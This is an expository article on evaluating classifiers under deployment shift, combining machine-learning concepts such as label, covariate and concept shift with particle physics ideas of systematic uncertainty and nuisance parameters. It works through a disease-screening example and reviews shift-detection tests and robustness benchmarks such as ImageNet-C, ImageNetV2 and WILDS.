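# Evaluating classifiers under deployment shift and systematic uncertainty

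## What a test accuracy measures and what it leaves out

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into a fixed set of classes, such as tumour and no tumour. Its developers fit it to labelled examples and then test it on others that they kept aside. Its accuracy is the share of these test examples that it classifies correctly. If the test examples come from the same distribution as the training data, as they do when someone splits one dataset at random, the result is the nominal accuracy. It measures how well the classifier works under the conditions in which that dataset was collected. The classifier is often used under other conditions, such as with older patients, a newer camera or a rarer disease. Any such difference between the test data and the data in use is a deployment shift.

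Two fields have worked on this problem, mostly separately. Machine-learning researchers study how far accuracy falls under a shift and whether they can predict or repair the loss. Particle physicists have used machine learning since the late 1980s, according to a review by Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) in *Machine Learning*. They usually want to estimate a quantity, such as the number of Higgs bosons in a dataset, and seldom care about a single classification. They want the error bar on that quantity to include their uncertainty about the detector.

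### Scores, thresholds and rates

Most classifiers give each case a score, which is higher the more the case resembles the positive class. The user picks a threshold and treats every case that scores above it as positive. Suppose a classifier that screens people for a disease flags 90% of those who have it at the chosen threshold, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 0.90. It also flags 5% of those who do not have the disease, so its false positive rate (FPR) is 0.05. One person in ten has the disease in the test data, compared with one in a hundred in deployment, and for now nothing else differs. The counts for 10,000 people in each setting are as follows.

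| | Test data (10% positive) | Deployment (1% positive) |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Sick people missed | 100 | 10 |
| Healthy people flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Healthy people passed | 8,550 | 9,405 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 94.95% |
| Precision | 67% | 15% |
| Accuracy of flagging nobody | 90% | 99% |

Accuracy, the share of all people whom the classifier sorts correctly, rises slightly. Precision, the share of flagged people who really have the disease, falls from 67% to 15%. The classifier is the same in both columns. Precision falls because there are a tenth as many sick people to find and slightly more healthy people to flag by mistake.

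The calculation is quickest in odds. The odds of disease among flagged people equal the odds in the whole population multiplied by TPR/FPR, which here is 0.90/0.05 = 18. Population odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become 2 to 11.

The table's last row shows why accuracy is hard to trust when positives are rare. In deployment, where 99% of people are healthy, a rule that flags nobody scores four points higher than the classifier but is useless, because it misses every sick person. Accuracy there depends almost entirely on how the classifier treats healthy people.

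Lowering the threshold raises both the true and the false positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these two rates against each other over all thresholds, and the area under it, the AUC, is a common summary. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Duarte and colleagues point out that the ROC curve does not depend on how common each class is. This makes AUC convenient for comparing classifiers across populations, but it also means that AUC does not reflect the loss of precision in the table, where it is identical in both columns.

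### Covariate, label and concept shift

These figures carry over from test to deployment only if the test and deployment cases are all drawn independently from the same distribution p(x, y) over inputs x and labels y. We write q for the distribution in deployment. A joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y), and each standard kind of shift changes one factor and keeps another fixed.

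- Covariate shift: q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y | x) = p(y | x). The inputs change in frequency, and each input keeps its label. A classifier that learned cats and dogs from photographs meets cartoons.
- Label shift: q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x | y) = p(x | y). The classes change in frequency, and the cases within each class look as they did before. A disease becomes rarer, and the people who have it show the same symptoms.
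- Concept shift: q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x). The same input now has a different label, or a different chance of having it. The name for a soft drink changes from one part of the United States to another.

The examples come from *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*. As a rule of thumb, the chapter suggests assuming covariate shift when the input causes the label and label shift when the label causes the input. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) starts from medical diagnosis because diseases (the labels) cause symptoms (the inputs).

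The screening example is a pure label shift. The chance that a flagged person is sick fell from 67% to 15%, so the probability of the label given the input changed, although the disease itself did not. If any such change counted as concept shift, every case of label shift would also be concept shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) avoids this overlap by also requiring q(x) = p(x) for concept shift, so the distribution of inputs stays the same and only their labels differ.

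That stricter case is also the worst one for an evaluator. The textbook chapter describes an example in which the correct labels for cats and dogs swap while the pictures stay the same. Unlabelled deployment data would then look just like the test data, and no method that examines only inputs could detect the change. Without some assumption linking p and q, nobody can guarantee anything about accuracy in deployment.

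*Available Guardrails* (2026) studies classifiers that may abstain, using user requests that include some outside the system's scope. When the out-of-scope share rose to 30%, a label shift, precision under the old settings fell to 0.753. Reweighting the data to the exact new shares brought precision back to 0.935, but the classifier then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the outcomes changed and the inputs did not, reweighting by input frequency could not help because those frequencies had stayed the same. Recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision to 0.913 at a shift severity of 5%, but about half the answers were lost. At 10%, the recalibrated classifier abstained on every request.

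Real shifts are often messier than any of the definitions. The textbook chapter describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, so a near-perfect test accuracy would not have shown whether the test worked for the intended patients. According to the chapter, standard corrections would probably not have fixed the problem.

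Test accuracy may not rank competing classifiers in the order of their performance in deployment. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) compared random test splits with deployment across devices, people and nearly three years of use in mines. The random split overstated performance by up to 0.41, and the ranking of configurations on that split did not predict their ranking in deployment.

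### Statistical and systematic uncertainty

Suppose a classifier gets 95% of 10,000 test items right. Another 10,000 items from the same source would give a slightly different figure. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that variation, is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) = 0.0022, or 0.22 percentage points. Using 40,000 items, four times as many, would halve it to 0.11 points, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. This variation is called statistical uncertainty, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to report it for language-model evaluations.

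The usual way to report it is a confidence interval. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give the standard definition. Let θ be the unknown quantity and D the dataset, and let a procedure turn D into an interval [θ₋(D), θ₊(D)]. The procedure yields 95% confidence intervals if, whatever the true θ,

P( θ₋(D) ≤ θ ≤ θ₊(D) ) ≥ 0.95,

where the probability runs over repeated draws of D. The frequency with which the intervals really do contain the truth is their coverage. In the example the interval is 95% ± 1.96 × 0.22 points, or 94.6% to 95.4%.

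Now suppose that deployment conditions lower the classifier's accuracy by 5 percentage points, to 90%. The interval stays the same. A million test items would narrow it to 94.96%–95.04%, which still excludes 90%. More test data therefore make the interval less likely to include the deployment accuracy. With 100 test items it includes 90% about 38% of the time, and with 10,000 it almost never does. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) accordingly advises evaluators to compare interval widths only after checking coverage and, where coverage fails, to check separately for a displaced centre and a badly estimated width.

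If an evaluator knew that accuracy would fall by exactly 5 points in deployment, they could subtract that bias from the test score. *UniCode* (2025), a paper on code-generation benchmarks, gives an example of a known bias. A model solves 80% of sound problems, but 6% of the benchmark's problems are faulty, and the model passes half of those. Its expected score is then 78.2%, which is 1.8 points too low at any sample size. At about 2,000 problems, this bias is as large as the half-width of the 95% interval, and with more problems it is larger than the half-width. An evaluator who knows the fraction of faulty problems and the model's pass rate on them can correct for the bias. Systematic uncertainty remains when nobody knows those two rates, or when the loss in deployment could plausibly be anything between zero and ten points.

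In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy over the broader universe of similar questions. An interval for generalized accuracy is more useful, but it still covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, and after a deployment shift the classifier may well receive inputs unlike them.

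### Nuisance parameters

Physicists represent an unknown condition as a parameter in the model. The few quantities an experiment is meant to measure are its parameters of interest. The rest are called nuisance parameters because "we must account for them even though we are not interested in them directly" (Cranmer, 2015, *Practical Statistics for the LHC*).

The screening classifier shows why one must. Suppose a health authority wants to know the share π of people with the disease, and has only the share that the classifier flags, which is

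π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR.

If a classifier has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05, it flags 5.85% of cases in a population where the share of positives, π, is 1%. If the false positive rate in this population is actually 0.06, the classifier flags 6.84%, and an analyst who still assumes 0.05 infers that π is 2.2%. This error of one percentage point in the false positive rate more than doubles the estimate of π. Here π is the parameter of interest and the false positive rate is a nuisance parameter. If the analyst instead wanted to estimate the classifier's precision in deployment, π would also be a nuisance parameter.

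The remedy is a second measurement. Cranmer describes physicists estimating an unknown background rate from a control region, which is part of the data that contains only background. The authority could do the same by screening 2,000 people from this population known to be healthy. That would estimate the false positive rate to within about half a percentage point, but the standard error on a share of 1% would still be nearly 0.6 points. Physicists include such uncertainty in the interval for π by either refitting the nuisance parameters at every value of π (profiling) or averaging over them (marginalising).

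Most of the two vocabularies can be matched term by term.

| Machine learning | Particle physics | Screening example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Working point | Score above which a person is flagged |
| True positive rate | Signal efficiency | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | Fake rate | 0.05, or perhaps 0.06 in deployment |
| Precision | Purity | 67% in the test data, 15% in deployment |
| Test distribution | Nominal simulation, ν = ν₀ | The original study population |
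| Deployment distribution | Real data, at an unknown ν | The people who come for screening |

The nuisance parameters ν index a continuous family of possible data distributions p(x | y, ν), as *Interpretable Uncertainty Quantification in AI for HEP* (2022) and Duarte and colleagues both describe. *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019) notes that machine-learning papers often use "covariate shift" for training at ν₀ and applying the result at another ν. "Deployment shift" is the safer term, because covariate shift strictly requires p(y | x) to stay the same, and here it usually changes. For example, if a new laboratory reagent raises everyone's readings, p(x | y) changes, and a given reading indicates a lower risk than before, so p(y | x) changes too.

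Duarte and colleagues attribute the systematic uncertainty to a mismatch between the data used to measure a classifier's performance and the data it is applied to. A flawed training set may produce a worse classifier, but it does not by itself cause this uncertainty. A classifier trained on poor data can therefore have well-known error rates if it is evaluated well, and an excellent classifier may have unknown error rates if it is not.

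### Systematic and epistemic uncertainty

Machine-learning papers more often divide uncertainty into aleatoric, meaning randomness in the outcome itself, and epistemic, meaning a lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes the first as "aka statistical" and the second as "aka systematic". *FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition* (Benato, Bhimji and colleagues, 2024) also treats "systematic" and "epistemic" as synonyms.

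Equating statistical with aleatoric uncertainty leads to a contradiction if taken literally. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe epistemic uncertainty as the part that more information can reduce and aleatoric uncertainty as the part that it cannot. Physicists, however, use "statistical uncertainty" for the part that shrinks as they collect more data. Duarte and colleagues attribute this conflict to a difference in viewpoint. Physicists imagine running the same experiment for longer, while those who use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" imagine gathering a different kind of information.

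Haußmann and colleagues keep the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separate from the one between statistical and systematic uncertainty, which seems right. Uncertainty about whether the next toss of a coin lands heads is aleatoric. Uncertainty about the coin's bias after 100 tosses is epistemic, because it is a gap in knowledge, and also statistical, because further tosses will close that gap. The standard error of 0.22 points on a test accuracy is likewise both, so equating epistemic with systematic uncertainty misclassifies it. In their scheme, uncertainty from deployment shift is epistemic and systematic, since more data from the original domain does not remove it.

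The confusion matters most when a classifier comes with an estimate of its epistemic uncertainty. Such estimates often come from the disagreement among several trained networks or from a probability distribution over one network's weights. They mostly reflect how differently training could have turned out, and Haußmann and colleagues warn that whether they grow under a shift depends on the method. Ten screening classifiers trained on one hospital's records may agree closely and all have a false positive rate of 0.06 at the next hospital.

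## Listing how deployment may differ from the test

An evaluator can't learn how the next hospital differs from the test by checking whether several trained classifiers agree, so the evaluator has to work out the differences and list them. The list starts from the decision the classifier is used for, because a change that matters for one decision can be irrelevant to another.

Suppose the health authority in the screening example plans to scan every flagged person and considers the scans worth their cost if at least one in ten finds the disease. The parameter of interest is then the precision in deployment, which was 15% in the example. If the authority cared mainly about missed cases, the parameter of interest would be the share of sick people the classifier labels healthy. That share does not depend on how common the disease is, so the list would not need to include the class frequency.

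The evaluator then considers whether the population, the instrument, the class frequencies or the labelling practice could differ in deployment or change over time. The evaluator must express each possible change as a number with a nominal value (the best estimate beforehand, often the value in the test data) and a range. For example, "different patients" is too vague, so the evaluator could replace it with "the share of people without the target disease who have another chronic illness, 20% in the test data and perhaps 10% to 30% in deployment", and then recompute the false positive rate for any value in that range.

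*A guide for deploying Deep Learning in LHC searches* (Nachman, 2019) describes how to do the recomputation. The analyst keeps the trained network fixed, because the question is how that network performs. The analyst then varies the test inputs within their uncertainties and records how the output changes.

### Where the ranges come from

Later calculations usually treat a range as one standard deviation of a bell curve, which assumes that the true value lies inside it about 68% of the time. Whether that assumption is justified depends on where the range came from.

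An auxiliary measurement is the best support for a choice of standard deviation. If the authority screens 2,000 healthy people, sampling theory justifies using the standard error of half a point as the standard deviation. Those people must come from the deployment population, and the laboratory must test them with the same instrument it will use in deployment, because otherwise the measurement is itself subject to deployment shift.

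Historical variation is weaker evidence. Suppose the false positive rate at five earlier hospitals was 4.2%, 4.8%, 5.1%, 5.5% and 6.4%. The standard deviation is 0.8 points, but with only five values, its 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.4 points, even if the rates follow a bell curve. Part of the spread is also sampling noise at each hospital. The calculation also assumes that the next hospital resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful if the rate has been rising each year.

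An expert may say that the false positive rate will be "between 3% and 8%". The standard deviation is 1.3 percentage points if the expert is 95% sure of this range, but 2.5 if the expert is only 68% sure. An evaluator should therefore ask for a probability along with the range, and compare the expert's earlier ranges with what happened, if records exist.

The difference between two rival models gives the least support. If one simulation of the patients predicts a false positive rate of 5% and another predicts 6%, the gap shows that the choice of model matters, but not how far either model is from the truth, since both may share a mistake. Taking the full gap or half of it as a standard deviation is a convention. Nachman adds that these two-point variations often combine many physical effects and may be inappropriate when a classifier uses many input features.

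### Six distortions in the Higgs dataset

The Higgs dataset of Benato and colleagues comes with a complete list of the ways deployment may differ from the test. The parameter of interest is the signal strength, the number of Higgs boson events divided by the number that the standard theory predicts. A script distorts the simulated collisions according to six nuisance parameters.

| Parameter | What it changes | Nominal value | Standard deviation | Permitted range |
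|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau energy scale | Measured momentum of the particles from a decaying tau | 1 | 0.01 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Jet energy scale | Measured momentum of jets, which are sprays of particles | 1 | 0.01 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Soft missing energy | Extra random noise in the missing energy | 0 | 1 (log-normal) | 0 to 5 |
| Top-quark background | Number of events with a pair of top quarks | 1 | 0.02 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
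| Diboson background | Number of events with two bosons | 1 | 0.25 | 0 to 2 |
| Total background | Number of all background events | 1 | 0.001 | 0.99 to 1.01 |

The standard deviations of the three background parameters range from 0.1% to 25%, but their effects on the number of events are nearly equal, so a list that gave only the percentages would make the 0.1% parameter look negligible. One dataset represents two weeks of collisions and contains on average 1,015 Higgs events, 44,192 top-quark events, 3,783 diboson events and about a million Z boson events. A change of one standard deviation therefore shifts the top-quark background by about 880 events, the diboson background by 950 and the total background by 1,050. Each shift is about as large as the Higgs signal, before a classifier removes any background.

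An error in the tau or jet energy scale changes many features at once. Physicists calculate the missing energy from the momenta of all the visible particles, so a 1% error in the tau momentum also changes the missing energy and every feature derived from either. It also changes which events meet the minimum momentum and enter the dataset. An analyst who shifted each feature separately by 1% would create events that no miscalibrated detector could record.

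The nominal value of the soft missing energy is at the bottom of its range because the script can only add noise, so an interval of plus or minus one standard deviation would make no sense for it.

Changing the total amount of background is a pure label shift between signal and background, since the background events keep the same distribution. Changing only the top-quark or diboson background alters the mixture within the background class, so a correction that assumes each class keeps its distribution would be wrong.

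The list is complete because the organisers wrote the script. Benato and colleagues call this the main limitation of their setup, because it leaves out biases that nobody expected.

### An inventory for the screening classifier

A comparable inventory for the screening classifier, with invented ranges, could look like this. The last column gives the precision when one parameter varies across its range and the others stay at their nominal values.

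| Condition | Parameter | Nominal value | Range | Source of the range | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class frequency | Share of people with the disease | 1% | ±0.3 points | Regional figures from past years | 11% to 19% |
| Population | Share of healthy people with another chronic illness | 20% | ±10 points | Expert judgement | 13% to 19% |
| Instrument | Shift of all scores under a new reagent, in standard deviations of the healthy scores | 0 | ±0.1 | Repeated tests on the same blood samples | 13% to 18% |
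| Time | True positive rate, as people come for screening earlier or later in the disease | 0.90 | ±0.03 | Results from past years | 15% to 16% |
| Labelling | Share of people recorded as healthy in the test data who were sick | 0% | 0% to 1% | Two rival diagnostic criteria | 15% to 18% |

The population row assumes that the classifier flags 13% of healthy people who have another chronic illness and 3% of those who do not. If 20% of healthy people are in the first group, the false positive rate is 5%, and if 30% are, it is 6%. The instrument row assumes bell-shaped scores with the same spread in both classes. The labelling row varies in one direction only, like the noise in the Higgs dataset. If 1% of the people recorded as healthy were sick and the classifier flagged 90% of them, those flags were correct, and the real false positive rate was 4.1%.

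No single row brings the precision below the authority's limit of 10%, but two together can. If 0.7% of people have the disease and 30% of healthy people have another chronic illness, the precision is 9.6%. The authority would gain most from better figures on how common the disease is. Uncertainty about the true positive rate hardly affects precision, but it would be the largest source of uncertainty if the parameter of interest were the share of sick people missed, which varies from 7% to 13% over the same range.

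An evaluator should also check for overlap between rows. The false positive rate varies between past hospitals partly because their patients and reagents differ, so adding a row for that variation to the population and instrument rows would count the same uncertainty twice.

### Detecting a shift without labels

Deployment inputs usually arrive long before their labels, so an evaluator can compare them with the test inputs without waiting for the labels. One method is to train a second classifier, called a domain classifier, to tell the two sets apart. With 1,000 inputs from each set, the evaluator can train it on half of each and score it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the domain classifier should get about 50% of the 1,000 held-out inputs right, with a standard error of 1.6 points, and would score above 52.6% by chance only 5% of the time. If it scores higher than that, the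 features it relies on most suggest what has changed.

A simpler method compares the original classifier's scores on the two sets. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of those scores. The gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the numbers of cases in the two sets. For 2,000 test cases and 500 deployment cases, this threshold is 0.068. Under the bell-curve assumption used above, the fall in positives from 10% to 1% produces a gap of 0.077 in the screening scores, so this sample is barely large enough to detect it. The reagent shift of 0.1 standard deviations produces a gap of only 0.04. Each set would need about 2,300 cases for the threshold to fall that low.

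In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) compared this score test with a test on image features. For the feature test, a neural network reduces each image to a list of numbers, and the analyst measures the distance between the lists from the two sets of images. The analyst then shuffles the images between the sets many times to see how large a distance chance alone produces. The researchers used chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, with 100 to 1,000 images in most of the deployment samples, and repeated each comparison 200 times.

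Neither type of test was sufficient on its own. The score test was better at detecting changes in how common a disease was, while the feature tests found fewer than half of those changes on average, even with 1,000 images. But when the proportion of women changed in the chest X-rays, the score test raised an alarm less than 5% of the time, no more often than it would by chance. It also found only 25% of scanner changes in samples of 250 mammography exams, where almost all the feature tests found at least 80%. With 1,000 images, a combination of both types detected nearly every kind of shift more than 80% of the time.

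Running several tests raises the chance of a false alarm. Roschewitz and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. A two-class problem needs one score test per class and one feature test, so each of the three tests uses a threshold of 0.05/3, or about 0.017. Their false-alarm rate stayed near 5%, except on the mammograms, where it was a little higher. They also kept all images from one mammography exam together, because treating related images as independent produces extra false alarms.

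Monitoring over time needs a further correction. If the weeks are independent, a weekly test at the 5% level has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing each week at 0.05/52, or about 0.001, keeps the yearly chance at or below 5% but makes small shifts harder to detect.

A test for shift can raise an alarm even when accuracy has not fallen. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, simulated a shift in two variables, one of which did not affect the outcome and was not used by the model. Three standard tests flagged both variables. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) likewise objects that methods that monitor only the inputs react to harmless drift in real data.

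The size of an input shift is also a poor guide to how much a classifier's performance will suffer. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists five prediction tasks with the same average Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap across features, 0.50. The change in accuracy between validation and test data ranged from 0.2% to 11.9%.

These tests also miss a harmful concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) compared 202 pairs of datasets, some with altered inputs and others with altered labelling. Two measures of the distance between inputs had an AUC of 0.0 at recognising altered labelling, because every pair with altered inputs scored higher than every pair with altered labelling.

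### Finding which shift caused a drop in accuracy

Once some deployment cases have labels, an evaluator can divide a drop in accuracy between kinds of shift. Let Z₀(x) be the expected loss on input x at the original site and Z₁(x) the expected loss on the same input at the new one. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, these are error rates. Singh and colleagues write the change in average loss as

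E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀],

where E₀ and E₁ are averages over the original and new sites. The term in brackets is the effect of meeting different inputs at the old error rates, which is covariate shift. The remaining term is the effect of different error rates on the same inputs, which they call outcome shift.

For example, suppose 20% of the people in the screening classifier's test data had another chronic illness. The classifier misclassified 13.5% of them and 3.5% of the rest, or 5.5% overall. At a new hospital, 30% of patients have such an illness, and the error rates are 15.5% and 4.5%, or 7.8% overall. With the new mix of patients but the old error rates, the overall rate would be 6.5%. The change in mix therefore accounts for 1.0 of the 2.3-point increase, and higher error rates within the groups account for the other 1.3. If we changed the error rates first,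 they would account for 1.2 points and the mix for 1.1, so the split depends a little on the order.

The formula fails if the new site has inputs the original site never had, because nobody knows the old error rate for them. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) compare error rates only over inputs that are reasonably common at both sites. They train a domain classifier to predict which site an input came from, and give most weight to the inputs it is least able to classify. They then split the change in overall error into three terms: one for moving from the original inputs to the shared ones, one for the change in error rates on the shared inputs, and one for moving from the shared inputs to the new ones.

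Cai and colleagues' examples show why the division is useful. A model trained to predict employment in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed a substantial part of the loss to changed error rates on inputs found in both states. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the data, and a new model that included it, still trained only on West Virginia, reached 70% in Maryland. Another model, trained only on people aged 25 or under, was 66% accurate in the general population. The method attributed most of that loss to inputs that were rare or absent in training, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When young people were only overrepresented in the training data, reweighting alone raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

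Label shift can mislead an evaluator who uses these methods. It also changes the probability of the label given the input, so part of its effect appears as outcome shift. Cai and colleagues note that an analyst can use the label in place of the inputs in their decomposition. The screening classifier's error rate is 10% among sick people and 5% among healthy people in both settings, so the change in overall error from 5.5% to 5.05% is due entirely to the mix of classes.

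Accuracy can also drop much more in one group than it does on average. Singh and colleagues developed a method called SHIFT that searches for such groups and then tests which variables could explain the drops. They applied it to a model that was trained at an academic hospital to predict unplanned readmissions and then moved to a hospital serving poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's data. The number of emergency department visits was the leading explanation for both covariate and outcome shift, which suggested that the variable had a different meaning at each hospital. The researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted it from their records differently. After they corrected this, covariate shift no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup.

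The readmission case is convincing because the researchers found the cause in the records, which is stronger evidence than the test alone. In one of their simulations with 8,000 cases from each site, SHIFT detected a real outcome shift in only 56% of runs, so a negative result does not rule out a harmed subgroup. SHIFT also keeps a variable as a possible explanation unless there is enough evidence against it, so a small dataset may leave many candidates.

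Oda measures the change in labelling separately from its effect on accuracy. One classifier uses the inputs alone to predict which dataset a case came from, and another uses the inputs and the label. If adding the label improves the prediction, similar inputs are labelled differently in the two datasets. Under pure covariate shift, the label does not reduce log loss. The inputs and label together can reduce it by at most ln 2, or 0.69, so a small reduction from the label is inconclusive if the inputs alone almost identify the dataset. On INSECTS, a dataset with documented changes in temperature, the inputs reduced log loss by 0.26 to 0.31 when predicting the period, and the labels reduced it by a further 0.13 to 0.24.

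Random variation in the labels makes the attribution even harder. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) tested an estimator on simulated data with a known concept shift of 1.0 and 10,000 cases from each site. The estimate stayed close to the true value when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 or less, but the shift became hard to identify when the standard deviation was far above 1.0.

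Some methods attribute to concept shift whatever performance loss they can't otherwise explain. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), on credit scoring, tests for a change in the composition of borrowers, then for covariate shift, and attributes the remaining loss to concept drift. That remaining loss will also include the effect of any covariate shift that the earlier steps modelled badly. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) instead looks for the smallest set of features whose changed relation to the outcome would account for the lost performance. An evaluator can check a short list of features against hospital or bank records, as Singh and colleagues did with the emergency visits.

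## Choosing and reading robustness benchmarks

Before release, an evaluator often has few or no labelled cases from the place where the classifier will be used. A robustness benchmark can partly make up for the missing data. It is a public dataset with two labelled test sets, one from the same conditions as the training data and one from changed conditions, and the evaluator compares the classifier's accuracy on the two. Researchers make the changed set by digitally altering existing cases, repeating the original data collection, or taking cases from another place, time or population.

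### Synthetic corruptions

ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, was for years the standard test for image classifiers. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, including noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Each corrupted image keeps its label, so any extra errors come from the corruption. The paper discourages training on these corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure how a classifier handles unfamiliar ones.

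Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(s, c) is the error rate on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) for the classifier / Σₛ E(s, c) for AlexNet.

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. In 2019, ResNet-50, then a standard network, had an error rate of 23.9% on clean images and an mCE of 76.7. This mCE means that ResNet-50 made about 77% as many errors as AlexNet, averaged over the corruptions, not that it misclassified 76.7% of the corrupted images.

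A network can lower its mCE just by classifying ordinary images better. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculate a relative mCE, subtracting each network's clean error from its error on corrupted images before dividing. AlexNet's clean error was 43.5% and ResNet-50's was 23.9%. Suppose fog raises these to averages of 80% and 60%. ResNet-50's corruption error is then 60/80, or 75%. But fog adds 36.5 points to AlexNet's error and 36.1 to ResNet-50's, so the relative figure is 99%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a negligible change in relative mCE between AlexNet and ResNet.

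The mean also combines very different results. ResNet-50's corruption error was 57 for brightness and 89 for glass blur, so an evaluator who expects a particular corruption should look up the error for that one.

Synthetic corruptions are most useful when the evaluator knows what will change and can imitate it. In the screening example, adding 0.1 standard deviations to every score imitates the new reagent. Synthetic corruptions are a poor substitute for changes nobody has described. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models and measured how much better each did under a shift than its ordinary accuracy would predict. Accuracy on corrupted images correlated at only 0.24 with this advantage on newly collected photographs. For resistance to adversarial attacks, which are small changes computed to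 fool a classifier, the correlation was −0.05. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, cite the same concern as a reason to study calibration on realistic shifts.

### Repeated data collection

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to build a new ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, without any distribution shift by following the original procedure. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals and paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to select those that showed the named object. The final set had 10,000 images, enough for a 95% confidence interval of about ±1 point on accuracy.

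Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new test set than on the old one. The best model on the old images fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, far more than sampling error could explain. Each extra point of accuracy on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the order of the models hardly changed. This is evidence against the suspicion that accuracy fell because researchers had tuned their models to the old test set for years. If they had, recent models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones.

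The more likely cause was a small difference in how the workers' answers were used to select images. The researchers made three versions of the set from the same candidate photographs and checked the labels in each by hand.

| How the researchers chose the images | Average share of workers who selected an image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original distribution of selection rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
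| At least 70% of workers selected the image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected images in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The original images had an average selection rate of 71%. A choice that many dataset builders would not think to report therefore changed accuracy by 14 points. Collecting a test set again is the right way to measure how much a score depends on such choices. It cannot predict the effect of a new camera or hospital, because the people repeating the collection try to keep those the same.

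### Natural shifts

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known collection of datasets for shifts between real places, times or populations. It has ten datasets, each with a label for the domain of every case, such as its hospital or country. In some datasets, the test domains are absent from training. In others, the domains are the same but their proportions change, and the classifier is judged on the domain where it does worst. The table gives some of the original results for models with standard training.

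| Dataset | Task | What changes | Reference score | Shifted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Find tumours in tissue images | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| GlobalWheat | Find wheat heads in photographs | Place and time | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| FMoW | Classify land use from satellite images | Year, and worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| CivilComments | Find toxic comments | Worst demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |

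Researchers usually take accuracy on held-out data from the training domains as the reference score, but the new domain may be harder even for a model trained on it. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded wheat heads are difficult to tell apart. Koh and colleagues therefore prefer to compare models on the same test data. Where they had enough data, they trained a second model on a mixture that included the new domain, tested both models on that domain, and reported the difference. For Camelyon17 they used the usual comparison, so the 22.9-point gap may include a difference in difficulty between hospitals.

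*Where Detectors Fail* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors of fake news on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Its detector, EGMD, scored 93.48% when trained and tested on a dataset also called Weibo, but 79.44% when trained on that dataset and tested on another, Weibo21, an apparent loss of 14.0 points. But EGMD reached only 91.63% on Weibo21 when trained on it, so if the test articles are comparable, the shift accounts for about 12.2 of those points.

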